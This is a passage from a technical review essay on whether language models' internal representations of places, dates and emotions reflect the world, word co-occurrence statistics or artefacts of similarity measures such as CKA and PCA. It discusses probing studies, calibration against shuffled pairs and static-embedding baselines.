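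| Names | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

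The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The New York set was by far the hardest, probably because few people write about individual schools and bus depots.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether such models learn a large collection of superficial statistics or something more coherent, and they argued for the latter. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the coordinates were easy to read. Prompting the model for a place's location made little difference, which suggests that it retrieves the location whenever it processes the name. The probes also worked on kinds of place they hadn't been trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole category, such as natural landmarks, out of the probes' training data, an average of 14.7 percent of the places on the 70B model's predicted map were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction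 was. The figure was 11.3 percent with the category included, and guessing would give 50 percent. They also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date, although nobody had given the model coordinates during training.

These results make it unlikely that the probe created the whole map. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the map reflects superficial statistics, because maps can also be recovered from simple word counts. In a 2009 study, *Language encodes geographical information*, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used newspaper text to compute similarities between the 50 largest American cities, then turned these into a layout that correlated with the cities' true latitudes and longitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such work covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own map is far larger and more accurate,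 but the improvement could come from more text.

### How a pattern in text can also be a trace of the world

A circle of months can come entirely from text and still reflect the seasons, just as a thermometer's reading depends entirely on the height of a column of liquid and still reflects the temperature. In the latent-variable model of Karkada and colleagues, the circle ultimately comes from the time of year. If the year had a different pattern of seasons, people would write differently, and a model trained on their writing would arrange the months differently.

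Some researchers nevertheless treat the two explanations as rivals. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the agreement between trained language models to shared architecture and shared data statistics, and concludes that it is not evidence of a common model of reality. But the statistics may be shared because writers describe the same reality, so the conclusion does not follow from shared statistics alone. Karkada and colleagues argue for the statistical explanation and also describe a colour wheel learned from text as a form of "perceptual grounding".

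The world the data describe can be fictional. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Nick Benesh studied the cities of Middle-earth in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. How often the cities appeared together in the books predicted their coordinates on the map of Middle-earth. Tolkien wrote with a consistent geography in mind, and it influenced which cities he mentioned together, just as American geography does in newspapers. An accurate map inside a model is therefore evidence about the world its training text describes, and is evidence about the real world only if that text is accurate.

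The explanations make different predictions only where descriptions differ from the world. Some patterns exist only in language. For example, the verb "may" shifts the representation of the month May away from its place among the other months. Other facts are common in the world but rare in text because people rarely bother to write them down.

### What writers leave out

Most ripe bananas are yellow, but "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people say no more than they need to in conversation. As a result, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), likely events are under-represented in text and unlikely ones over-represented.

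Omissions distort co-occurrence when the decision to mention something depends on the combination. Suppose 90 out of 100 bananas are yellow and the other 10 are green. If writers mention the colour of one yellow banana in 90 but one green banana in five, readers will see "green banana" twice as often as "yellow banana". Independent omissions don't have this effect. If writers mention half of all snowstorms and a tenth of all sledge rides, and decide about each independently, they mention both in a twentieth of the cases where both occur. The co-occurrence expected by chance also falls to a twentieth of its original level, so the PMI stays the same.

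Colour is therefore a good test of whether models follow phrase counts or the world. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of 521 objects and compared the answers with human judgements. The colour that most often precedes an object's name in books was right for 36.3 percent of objects. Small models did about as well, and one, RoBERTa, ranked green highest for bananas. The largest model, Google's PaLM 540B, reached 64.9 percent after seeing five examples. For objects with a single typical colour, it reached 80.8 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for the book counts.

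As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion weights, the correlation between its answers and human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Where the real colours differ from those suggested by the simplest counts, larger models thus moved towards the real colours. But these models learned only from text, so the correct colours must have come from it. Liu and colleagues counted only two- and three-word phrases, and a model could have learned the colour of bananas from a longer passage about how they ripen. The result rules out copying of short phrases, but the models could still have learned from richer statistics.

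Larger models and datasets do not always make up for what the data omit. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied image captions. Caption writers seldom mention positions, exact numbers, absences, or what happened before and after. The researchers estimate that only 0.1 percent of LAION's billions of captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. Open vision-language models scored on average 54 points below people on tests of reasoning about such information unless their training included suitable data. Using larger models or more captions did not close the gap, but giving caption writers more detailed instructions did help.

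Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because yellow looks much the same on a banana and on a taxi, so a model can combine what it knows about yellow with what it knows about bananas. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model that has seen one learns little about the other. Whether a model can recover an unreported fact then depends on how much related text it has, as well as on its size.

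### When one description covers several events

The derivation for pictures and words requires every event to have a different description, but real descriptions don't meet this requirement. Suppose light snow and blizzards are equally common, and schools close during light snow as often as chance would predict but during blizzards four times as often as chance would predict. The PMI with school closures is then 0 for light snow and log 4, or 1.39, for blizzards. If writers call both "snow", the word co-occurs with closures at 2.5 times the chance rate, the average of the two, and its PMI is 0.92. Text then gives one intermediate value for both kinds of snow, while a camera could record two distinct values.

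Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text can each convey things the other cannot, such as the full appearance of a total solar eclipse or a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two models' arrangements match only up to a limit set by the information their data share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave a closer match with vision models, as the weaker hypothesis predicts. This hypothesis keeps the idea that the arrangements have a shared source, but it drops the claim that they converge on a single endpoint, since models with different kinds of input would keep different arrangements however large they became.

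### What an arrangement is about

Even a perfect match of structure does not establish what the structure represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog can also occur when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light, and it correlates with a certain pattern of light on the retina. Correlation alone cannot show whether the state represents only dogs, either dogs or badly lit horses, or the pattern of light.

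Scores that compare arrangements have the same limitation. The circle of months would be the same for models trained on Australian and on Canadian text, although December is warm in one country and cold in the other. We therefore can't tell from the circle alone whether its top stands for midwinter or midsummer. Similarly, Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, note that one could not tell from earlier maps made from text which axis was latitude and which was longitude, or whether north and south were reversed.

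One reply is that links to other concepts narrow the possibilities. For example, December's position relative to "snow" and "beach" would distinguish the two countries' models. But these are still relations among words, and critics of language models object that relations among symbols never connect the symbols to things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) illustrates the objection with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form a figure.

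Landau and Keren favour a different reply, based on what a state does. On theories such as Ruth Millikan's, a state represents whatever its function is to track, and that function comes from evolution. Language models did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea's version allows a state to gain a function through learning, when it reliably helps a system succeed. To show that a circle represents the months, researchers would then have to find which later parts of the model use it and which tasks it helps with. Without such work, Landau and Keren argue, the evidence supports only the modest reading of the hypothesis, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

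*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains what the modest reading predicts. If models share structure because they face similar demands, their agreement should be partial, and two models built for different purposes can differ permanently without either being wrong. The view that all models are approximating one reality implies instead that any remaining difference between them is a sign of incomplete learning.

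### Feelings and the vocabulary of feelings

For emotions, at least two things could shape the arrangement as the seasons do for months. One is how people feel and act. Insults make people angry, angry people shout, and few people go from terror to serenity within a minute. A writer who reports such episodes accurately will put "angry" near "shouted" and far from "serene". The other is the conventions people follow when they describe emotions, including fixed pairs such as "joy and sorrow", stock signs such as a pounding heart, and a shared sense of which words are near-synonyms. Either could make a model separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions.

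Middle-earth is a useful comparison because much writing about emotion is also fiction. A model could recover exactly how novelists arrange the emotions, and its arrangement would then reflect the world the novels describe. But measuring the model cannot show whether the novelists are right about feelings.

The assumptions that link text to the world also hold less well for emotions. Writers tend to leave out grief at a funeral because readers expect it, but mention laughter because it is unusual, so text may understate how closely funerals and grief go together. Someone who says "I'm fine" may be content, resentful or in despair. Feelings are also harder to record without words than bananas or snowstorms, so it is harder to find where text misrepresents them.

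Researchers could tell whether a model's arrangement of emotions reflects people's feelings or their descriptions of those feelings if the two followed different patterns. Suppose that people who rated their feelings every hour moved from anger to sadness much more often than from anger to fear, while writers mentioned anger mostly alongside fear. A model that placed anger next to fear would then reflect the descriptions. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings can't provide this test because they are also judgements of words.

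## Third view: some of the agreement comes from the measurement

Two models can also look alike because of how researchers compare them. Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, regardless of what the networks have learned. If every model is given the same stories, that alone can make the results similar. Routine steps, such as subtracting an average, can also introduce patterns.

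### Why large networks score higher

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a high score to two networks that both represent inputs as vectors that are all at right angles to each other, even though the networks share no structure. Wide networks can come close to this by chance, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

*From Plato to Aristotle* derives the size of the effect. If a researcher randomly shuffles which input in network A corresponds to which in network B, the average CKA is

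√(D(A) × D(B)) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D is each network's participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which its activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and 10 effective directions in each network, chance gives a CKA of about 0.01. With 500 directions in each, it gives 0.49.

Networks that are somewhat alike also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues prove, in an idealised model, that if the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as networks get wider, however weak their true similarity. They also measured the chance threshold for two families of image networks on the same 1,024 pictures, and found that it rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88).

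Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random vectors are a good guide to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. They suggest that a wider network has room to keep the directions for different attributes closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less. Across 30 models, the attribute directions they extracted were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, but the full activations were not. On this account, part of the rise in similarity with width is real.

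Choosing the best layer is a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so many of them compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The actual inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it still grows with depth. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated models with 128 layers had higher best scores than unrelated models with two layers.

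Neither problem affects the main results on emotions much. Jeong compared models by the Spearman correlation between their dissimilarity matrices, and Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of that measure stayed near zero at every width they tested. Jeong also chose each model's layer without reference to the other models, so the choice could not favour layers that happened to agree. Even CKA has a low chance level for emotion vectors, because they vary in few directions. With 171 emotions and a participation ratio of 8, as in the larger Gemma 2 models, the chance level is 8/170, or about 0.05. The inflation matters much more for the broader claim that networks of all kinds converge as they grow.

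### Correcting the scores with shuffled pairs

Huh and colleagues based part of that claim on 1,024 pictures and their captions. In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a correction for both kinds of inflation:

1. Compute the similarity between every layer of the vision model and every layer of the language model, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest again.
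3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, pool the results with the real score, and sort them. The threshold is the score 95 percent of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score, counting anything below the threshold as zero:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The second step runs the same search over layers on the shuffled data as on the real data, so the threshold includes any agreement that the search adds.

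Suppose two small models have a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while two large models have a best CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20. The large models seemed more alike only because chance would have given them a higher score.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards. For Procrustes alignment, which they tested on fewer pairs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar contrast.

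The correction removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict on both global and local measures.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that, as networks become more capable, they increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

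### Whether the correction removes too much

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) objects to calibrating the maximum over layers. The chance level for nearest neighbours is the same at every layer, but for CKA it is highest at the layers with the most effective directions. Those may not be the layers where the two models really agree, so the threshold can come from one pair of layers and the real score from another.

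An invented example shows how this can reverse a trend:

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Best real score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level at the layers with that score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level at any layers | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated with the chance level at the same layers | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The large models agree more closely than the small models at layers where chance contributes little. But they also have a layer with many effective directions, so the calibrated maximum makes them look less alike than the small ones.

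Similarly, for LLaMA-1, an early family of models from Meta, calibrating the maximum changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. This drop was predictable from the features of single models. When the layer was instead fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. This analysis used the same preparation of the activations as Huh and colleagues.

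One of Gröger and colleagues' results does not fit this explanation. They tested an unbiased version of CKA, whose average chance level is zero at every layer. By the reasoning in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calibration should have barely changed its trend, but its correlation with performance fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The threshold is a sound test of whether two models agree at all, but it is less suitable for comparing how much small and large models agree, so whether global similarity grows with model size remains open.

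In another reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways at once. Nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. A difference between their results could therefore come from the scale at which they compare or from their use of exact distances.

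To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the share of links that two models' trees have in common. They then made stricter versions of both this measure and nearest neighbours, in which each shared link counts for less if its length differs between the models:

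weight = exp( −|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / τ )

Here the lengths are relative to each model's overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter.

After the calibration that Gröger et al. used, neighbour overlap and tree overlap both generally rose with model capability. Requiring the distances to match weakened the agreement and flattened the trend for both measures. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

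However, the strict settings heavily penalize small differences. If a link is 10 percent longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Models could therefore have broadly similar distances and still fail at the strict settings.

The trees also reflect less global structure than they seem to, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models that *From Plato to Aristotle* examined, about 88 percent of the links the trees shared were of this kind. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but their number did not clearly grow with model size, so the trees are weak evidence for global convergence.

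Even the agreement on neighbours collapses on larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed, as Koepke and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The ten nearest pictures are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 but the closest 0.001 percent of a million, which makes the test much finer. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the agreement stays nearly stable in several comparisons if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models may therefore agree on which pictures belong in the same broad group without agreeing on which two are most alike.

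The pleasantness axis is also a large-scale feature, so this dispute is relevant to whether general convergence can explain it. The dispute does not undermine the finding that language models share the axis, because that finding depends on high agreement between models that all learned from text, not on agreement growing with model size.

### When every model reads the same stories

Shuffling breaks the link between the joy stories in one model and those in another, so it corrects for any agreement that would arise between unrelated items. But if both models are given the same joy stories, shuffling also removes whatever the stories themselves contribute from the shuffled data, and the calibrated score then counts that contribution as agreement between the models.

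Suppose the stories about joy and the stories about pride both mention crowds and applause, while those about grief mention hospitals. Any system that gives similar vectors to texts with similar words will place joy closer to pride than to grief. Two such systems will agree, even if neither has learned anything about emotions. Bangachev and colleagues note that the networks in a comparison differ in design and weights and share only the data that researchers feed them.

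Gröger and colleagues tested networks with random weights on shared inputs. CKA rose with width, and calibration brought it back to zero. But those inputs were random numbers, with no groups or themes for the networks to pass on. Stories sorted by emotion have both, so the test does not show that calibration would remove the influence of groups and themes.

Giving each model stories on different topics, as Hollowell did, guards against accidents in particular stories but not against the writer's habits.

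*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) helps with that by using stories from a second writer, Qwen2.5-7B. An independent project had produced them by giving the model Anthropic's instructions. Qwen was much less reliable, and the project discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion. It kept 709 stories about twelve emotions. Both writers are language models that learned from human prose, so they probably share many conventions, and stories by people would be a stronger control.

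Researchers can also measure what the stories contribute by replacing the model with something simpler. Barenholtz averaged the static embeddings of the words in each story and built emotion vectors from these averages. The vectors picked out each emotion's stories on new topics far better than chance, although the instructions had banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The other words in the stories therefore still carry information about the emotion.

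Static embeddings were themselves learned from a large body of text, so if they reproduce the arrangement, the cause could be either the vocabulary of these stories or the word associations described in the first view. Plain word counts contain nothing learned from other text, and in Hollowell's test they still matched most of the emotions across separate halves of the topics.

A partial correlation can estimate how much agreement is left after allowing for such a baseline. Suppose two models' dissimilarity matrices correlate at 0.83, and each correlates at 0.80 with a matrix built from word counts. The correlation that remains is

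(0.83 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.36 = 0.53

In this invented case, the models would share a good deal beyond the vocabulary of the stories, but much less than 0.83 suggests.

The correction can also remove too much. If the stories are typical of how people write about emotions, their vocabulary follows the same pattern that the models learned in training, and correcting for the vocabulary would remove part of that pattern. New stories from a different writer are therefore more informative than a statistical adjustment to the old ones.

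### One model measured in two ways

The method of extraction can matter even more than the stories. Jeong found agreement between model families using activations recorded while the models read passages, but other studies record activations while a model writes a story about an emotion. Jeong also compared the two methods within single models, using 16-bit arithmetic for both. The emotion patterns correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is much less agreement than Jeong found between different models measured the same way.

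Jeong also compared two versions of the writing-based method, which differed in eight settings:

- the prompts
- the number of stories
- whether the model always chose the likeliest next token
- the maximum length
- the position in the text
- the layer
- the use of a chat format
- the baseline

The patterns from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama), though many papers would describe both versions with the same phrase.

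Numerical precision also affected the results. Running a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. When the rest of the writing-based method stayed the same, patterns from the two precisions correlated at 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. The choice of software made no practical difference. Two common libraries, tested on Llama 3.2 3B, produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.999998.

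These results come from two models. The eight settings changed together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Jeong's text also treats two of the four conditions as identical but reports different correlations for them. The plot labels one of these conditions as 16-bit precision and the other as 8-bit, which would better explain the difference.

Some of the low correlations may come from noise. One version used five story templates with ten stories each, and the model always chose the most likely next token. Unless the prompts varied within a template, its ten stories would be identical, leaving only five distinct texts per emotion. Repeating each method on new stories and correlating the results with the original ones would help check for noise. If those correlations were also near zero, the low correlations between methods would be little evidence about how the model represents emotions.

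The effects of separate changes are evidently not additive. In Mistral, changing only from reading to writing gave a correlation of 0.09, but changing the precision as well raised it to 0.41. Jeong concludes that a correlation between two published studies can't be attributed to any single difference between them.

### When all activations point nearly the same way

Cosines are hard to interpret when a model has high anisotropy, meaning its activations all point in almost the same direction. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for twenty unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday". The tuned version of Mistral scored 0.49, and the base version of Gemma-3 1B scored 0.997.

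If activations have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.997, the part they share has a squared length of about 0.997. The part that distinguishes one sentence from another has a squared length of only about 0.003, so its length is √0.003, or about 0.05.

Subtracting the average removes a shared part that is the same for every text, so high anisotropy does not always spoil the comparison. But if the shared part is stronger for some texts than for others, the differences between emotions lie mostly along one direction. The cosine between two emotion vectors is then near 1 if they fall on the same side of the average and near −1 if they fall on opposite sides. Small differences in other directions determine the order of pairs within each group, and a Spearman correlation uses that order.

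Gemma's cosines are consistent with this explanation. Their standard deviation was 0.333, compared with less than 0.13 in the base versions of the five families that agreed. Gemma's correlations with every other model, even its own tuned version, were equally low, as one would expect from a faulty measurement. But Jeong could not rule out that rounding errors caused part of the anisotropy. In 16-bit arithmetic, the model produced invalid values from about layer 12 onward, though the emotion vectors came from layer 9.

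Running Gemma-3 1B again with more precise arithmetic would help show whether it really arranges emotions differently. Removing the dominant directions from the activations before computing cosines would also help.

### How the baseline changes an angle

A concept vector is always a difference from some baseline, and the choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent pain separately from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. Changing the baseline raised the cosine between their pain and fear vectors from 0.12, which suggests that the two concepts are nearly unrelated, to 0.58, which suggests that they overlap considerably.

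Barenholtz describes how the study built the pain vector by subtracting the average activation on five kinds of control sentence, including fear sentences, from the average activation on pain sentences. This removes some of what pain and fear have in common. The second version of the study added baselines, including a neutral one, that are the same for every concept.

Changing the baseline can cut the cosine between two concept vectors by more than half, even when the activations stay the same. Suppose that, measured from neutral text, the vectors for pain (P) and fear (F) have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Now measure pain from the average of five categories, fear and four neutral ones, and measure fear from the equivalent average with pain in it. The vectors become P − F/5 and F − P/5. Their dot product is 0.224 and each has a squared length of 0.8, so the cosine drops to 0.28.

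Both baselines are valid. A baseline that includes fear shows what distinguishes pain from similar states, while a neutral baseline shows everything that distinguishes pain from ordinary text, including its unpleasantness. But a claim that a model represents two concepts "distinctly" needs to specify the baseline, and comparisons between models must use the same one.

Subtracting the average of all the concepts has a more predictable effect. The resulting vectors v₁ to vₙ sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. If every vector has length L, expanding the square gives

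0 = nL² + (sum of the dot products over all ordered pairs)

There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing each dot product by L² turns it into a cosine. The average cosine is therefore

−n / (n(n − 1)) = −1/(n − 1)

With 171 emotions, this is −0.006, which is negligible. With the 21 categories in Jeong's study it is −0.05, and with six emotions it is −0.2. In a study of three emotions with vectors of equal length, every pair would have a cosine of exactly −0.5. With two emotions, the cosine is always −1, so even joy and contentment would appear to be opposites.

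When the vectors differ in length, the average dot product is still negative, but the average cosine need not equal −1/(n − 1). This negative average does not by itself make two models' similarities correlate, because a correlation does not depend on the average of each list. It can mislead a researcher who treats a negative cosine as evidence that two concepts are opposed, because in a small set, subtracting the mean may be enough to produce a cosine of −0.2.

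### Waves and horseshoes from any smooth data

Principal components can also produce striking shapes from ordinary data. For example, suppose 300 points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a sequence, where each point is the previous one plus a random step. The principal components are very nearly cosine waves, even though nothing in the data oscillates or bends back. The first completes half a cycle from the start of the sequence to the end, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on.

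The components' shares of the variance are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to π²/6. The first component therefore explains 6/π², or 61 percent, of the variance, and the second explains 15 percent. A plot of the first two components looks orderly and low-dimensional. Because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1, the points lie along a parabola, which resembles a horseshoe.

A horseshoe requires only that neighbouring points are similar and that similarity declines steadily with distance along the list. If the last point is also next to the first, the horseshoe closes into a ring.

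Researchers in other fields have found the same shapes. In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (2008), Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes found them in the voting records of US House members. They showed that a horseshoe appears when similarity falls off exponentially with distance along a line, in this case the political spectrum from left to right.

Geneticists who mapped the principal components of human genetic variation found these shapes, in the form of gradients and waves, and mistakenly read them as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting Principal Component Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation* (John Novembre and Matthew Stephens, 2008) shows that similar patterns arise in simulations without such migrations, as long as people who live near each other tend to be genetically similar. *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component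 Analysis* (Maxwell Shinn, 2023) describes a similar problem in data recorded over time, such as brain activity, where smooth signals can yield oscillating components even when nothing oscillates.

The circle of months and the curve of years are therefore real evidence that a model treats nearby months or years as similar, but they do not show that it has a special mechanism for dates or where the similarity came from. Karkada and colleagues derive the shapes from word counts that decline with distance, but any other source of smoothly declining similarity would produce much the same plot.

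Details are more informative than the overall shape. The kinks that Karkada and colleagues found at the two world wars depend on how people write about those years, so a general tendency towards smoothness would not predict them. Engels and colleagues disrupted calendar arithmetic by altering the circles. Their experiments provide evidence about the model that a plot of components could not.

The same effect could produce what looks like an arousal axis. Suppose emotions differed only in pleasantness, and the similarity between two emotions declined smoothly as their difference in pleasantness grew. The second component would then separate the emotions at both extremes from those in the middle. If people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more intense than mild ones, this component would correlate with arousal ratings even though the model had no axis for arousal.

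This cannot be the whole explanation in Claude. Serene and playful states are both pleasant but lie at opposite ends of the second component, and a curve that depended only on pleasantness would place them close together. For other models, researchers could test this by fitting the second component as a quadratic function of the first and checking whether the residuals still correlate with arousal.

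## Does the arrangement hold more than word associations?

If word associations alone produce an arrangement, vectors that contain only those associations should reproduce it. A researcher can test this by repeating a published experiment with averaged static word embeddings in place of the model's activations, keeping the stimuli, probe and scoring the same.

Barenholtz applied this control to four published claims, about places, dates, pain and emotions. The static embeddings came from GloVe, word2vec and a similar method called fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. Barenholtz represented a name, sentence or story as the average of its word vectors, which discards word order.

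The result is a lower bound on what word associations can do. A static vector combines all the uses of a word, while a finer record of associations would keep them separate. GloVe was also trained on only 6 billion tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for Llama-2, so Llama-2 could have learned far more associations. If a language model does better than the averages, its advantage may come from richer associations, something of a different kind, or both.

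### Places and dates

For places and dates, Barenholtz used the names and train-test split from Gurnee and Tegmark, who had argued that language models learn more than superficial statistics. On held-out names, word averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for historical figures' years of death. In the same analysis, Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for years of death.

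Most of Llama's advantage over the static embeddings arises in its layers. Its longer activations do not explain the advantage, because R² fell by only one or two points when Barenholtz cut them to 300 components. Having all the fragments of a name available does not explain it either, because averaging Llama's input embeddings over the whole name gave an R² of 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings.

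Among other things, the layers work out which entity a name refers to. A word average for "Springfield" mixes every town with that name. Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec to separate this ambiguity from the associations themselves. It gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article. The table compares the methods on the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

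| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error, places | R², year of death | Typical error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
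| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors' score for year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama's. On places, their R² is nearly the same as that of Pythia, a smaller open research model, but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so it mostly reflects the few places that a probe puts thousands of kilometres from their true location. The article vectors probably make fewer of these huge mistakes but are less precise elsewhere.

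The comparison favours the article vectors in other ways too. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, which Llama has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. They exist for only 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the historical figures, and these items are easier for every method. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to locate Paris roughly, once someone has settled which Paris is meant.

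Such a probe can use a place name's associations with individual words. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words indicates a longitude by itself, but a probe can estimate one by adding up hundreds of such associations.

### Sorting into groups or drawing a map

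A probe could score well by identifying a place's country and then predicting a point near the middle of it. Barenholtz tested how well this strategy could work by using an oracle that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama's scores. An equivalent oracle given the true century reached 1.00 for year of death.

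Barenholtz then subtracted each group's average from the predictions and the true values, and correlated the remainders. Within countries, Llama's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method's correlation exceeded 0.12 in the main comparison. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from putting items in the right country or century, which richer word associations could also explain. A real map or timeline should also order items within those groups.

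For dates, this conclusion is too strong. The figures' deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so only about 0.4 percent of the variation lies within centuries. A probe that read a continuous timeline with some blur would therefore also order people poorly within a century. If its errors are the same size everywhere, the expected correlation within groups is

r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) )

where w is the share of the variation that lies within groups. With w = 0.004, this gives 0.12 for Llama, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. The measured values were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. They are what a blurred timeline would produce, so they give no sign that the models sort people into centuries instead.

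For places, the same formula supports Barenholtz. About 4 percent of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so a uniform blur would give within-country correlations of 0.48 for Llama and 0.19 for GloVe. The measured correlations were clearly lower, at 0.35 and 0.06. Replacing each of Llama's latitude predictions with Llama's average prediction for the place's actual country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences it predicted within countries were mostly noise.

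A harder test leaves out a whole continent when fitting the probe. Every method then did worse than guessing the average location of the held-out places, with R² between −0.94 and −0.03. With the Americas left out, the typical error in longitude was more than 140 degrees for both language models and for GloVe and word2vec. On held-out periods of history, the language models did slightly better than guessing (R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama), and the static vectors did worse.

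This failure is evidence against a single straight axis for longitude in the activations, but not against every kind of map. In the word-count theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe computes a position by adding up waves that run across the whole map. A sum of waves that fits Europe, Africa and Asia may give wrong positions across the Atlantic, even if the model places the Americas sensibly.

### Subtracting what static vectors predict

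Barenholtz also asked whether the location information in Llama is the same information that static vectors contain. This analysis has three steps:

1. Fit a linear map B that predicts the activations A from the static vectors S, using only the training items.
2. Split the activations of every item into the predicted part and the residual, A = SB + (A − SB).
3. Train a new probe on the residual alone.

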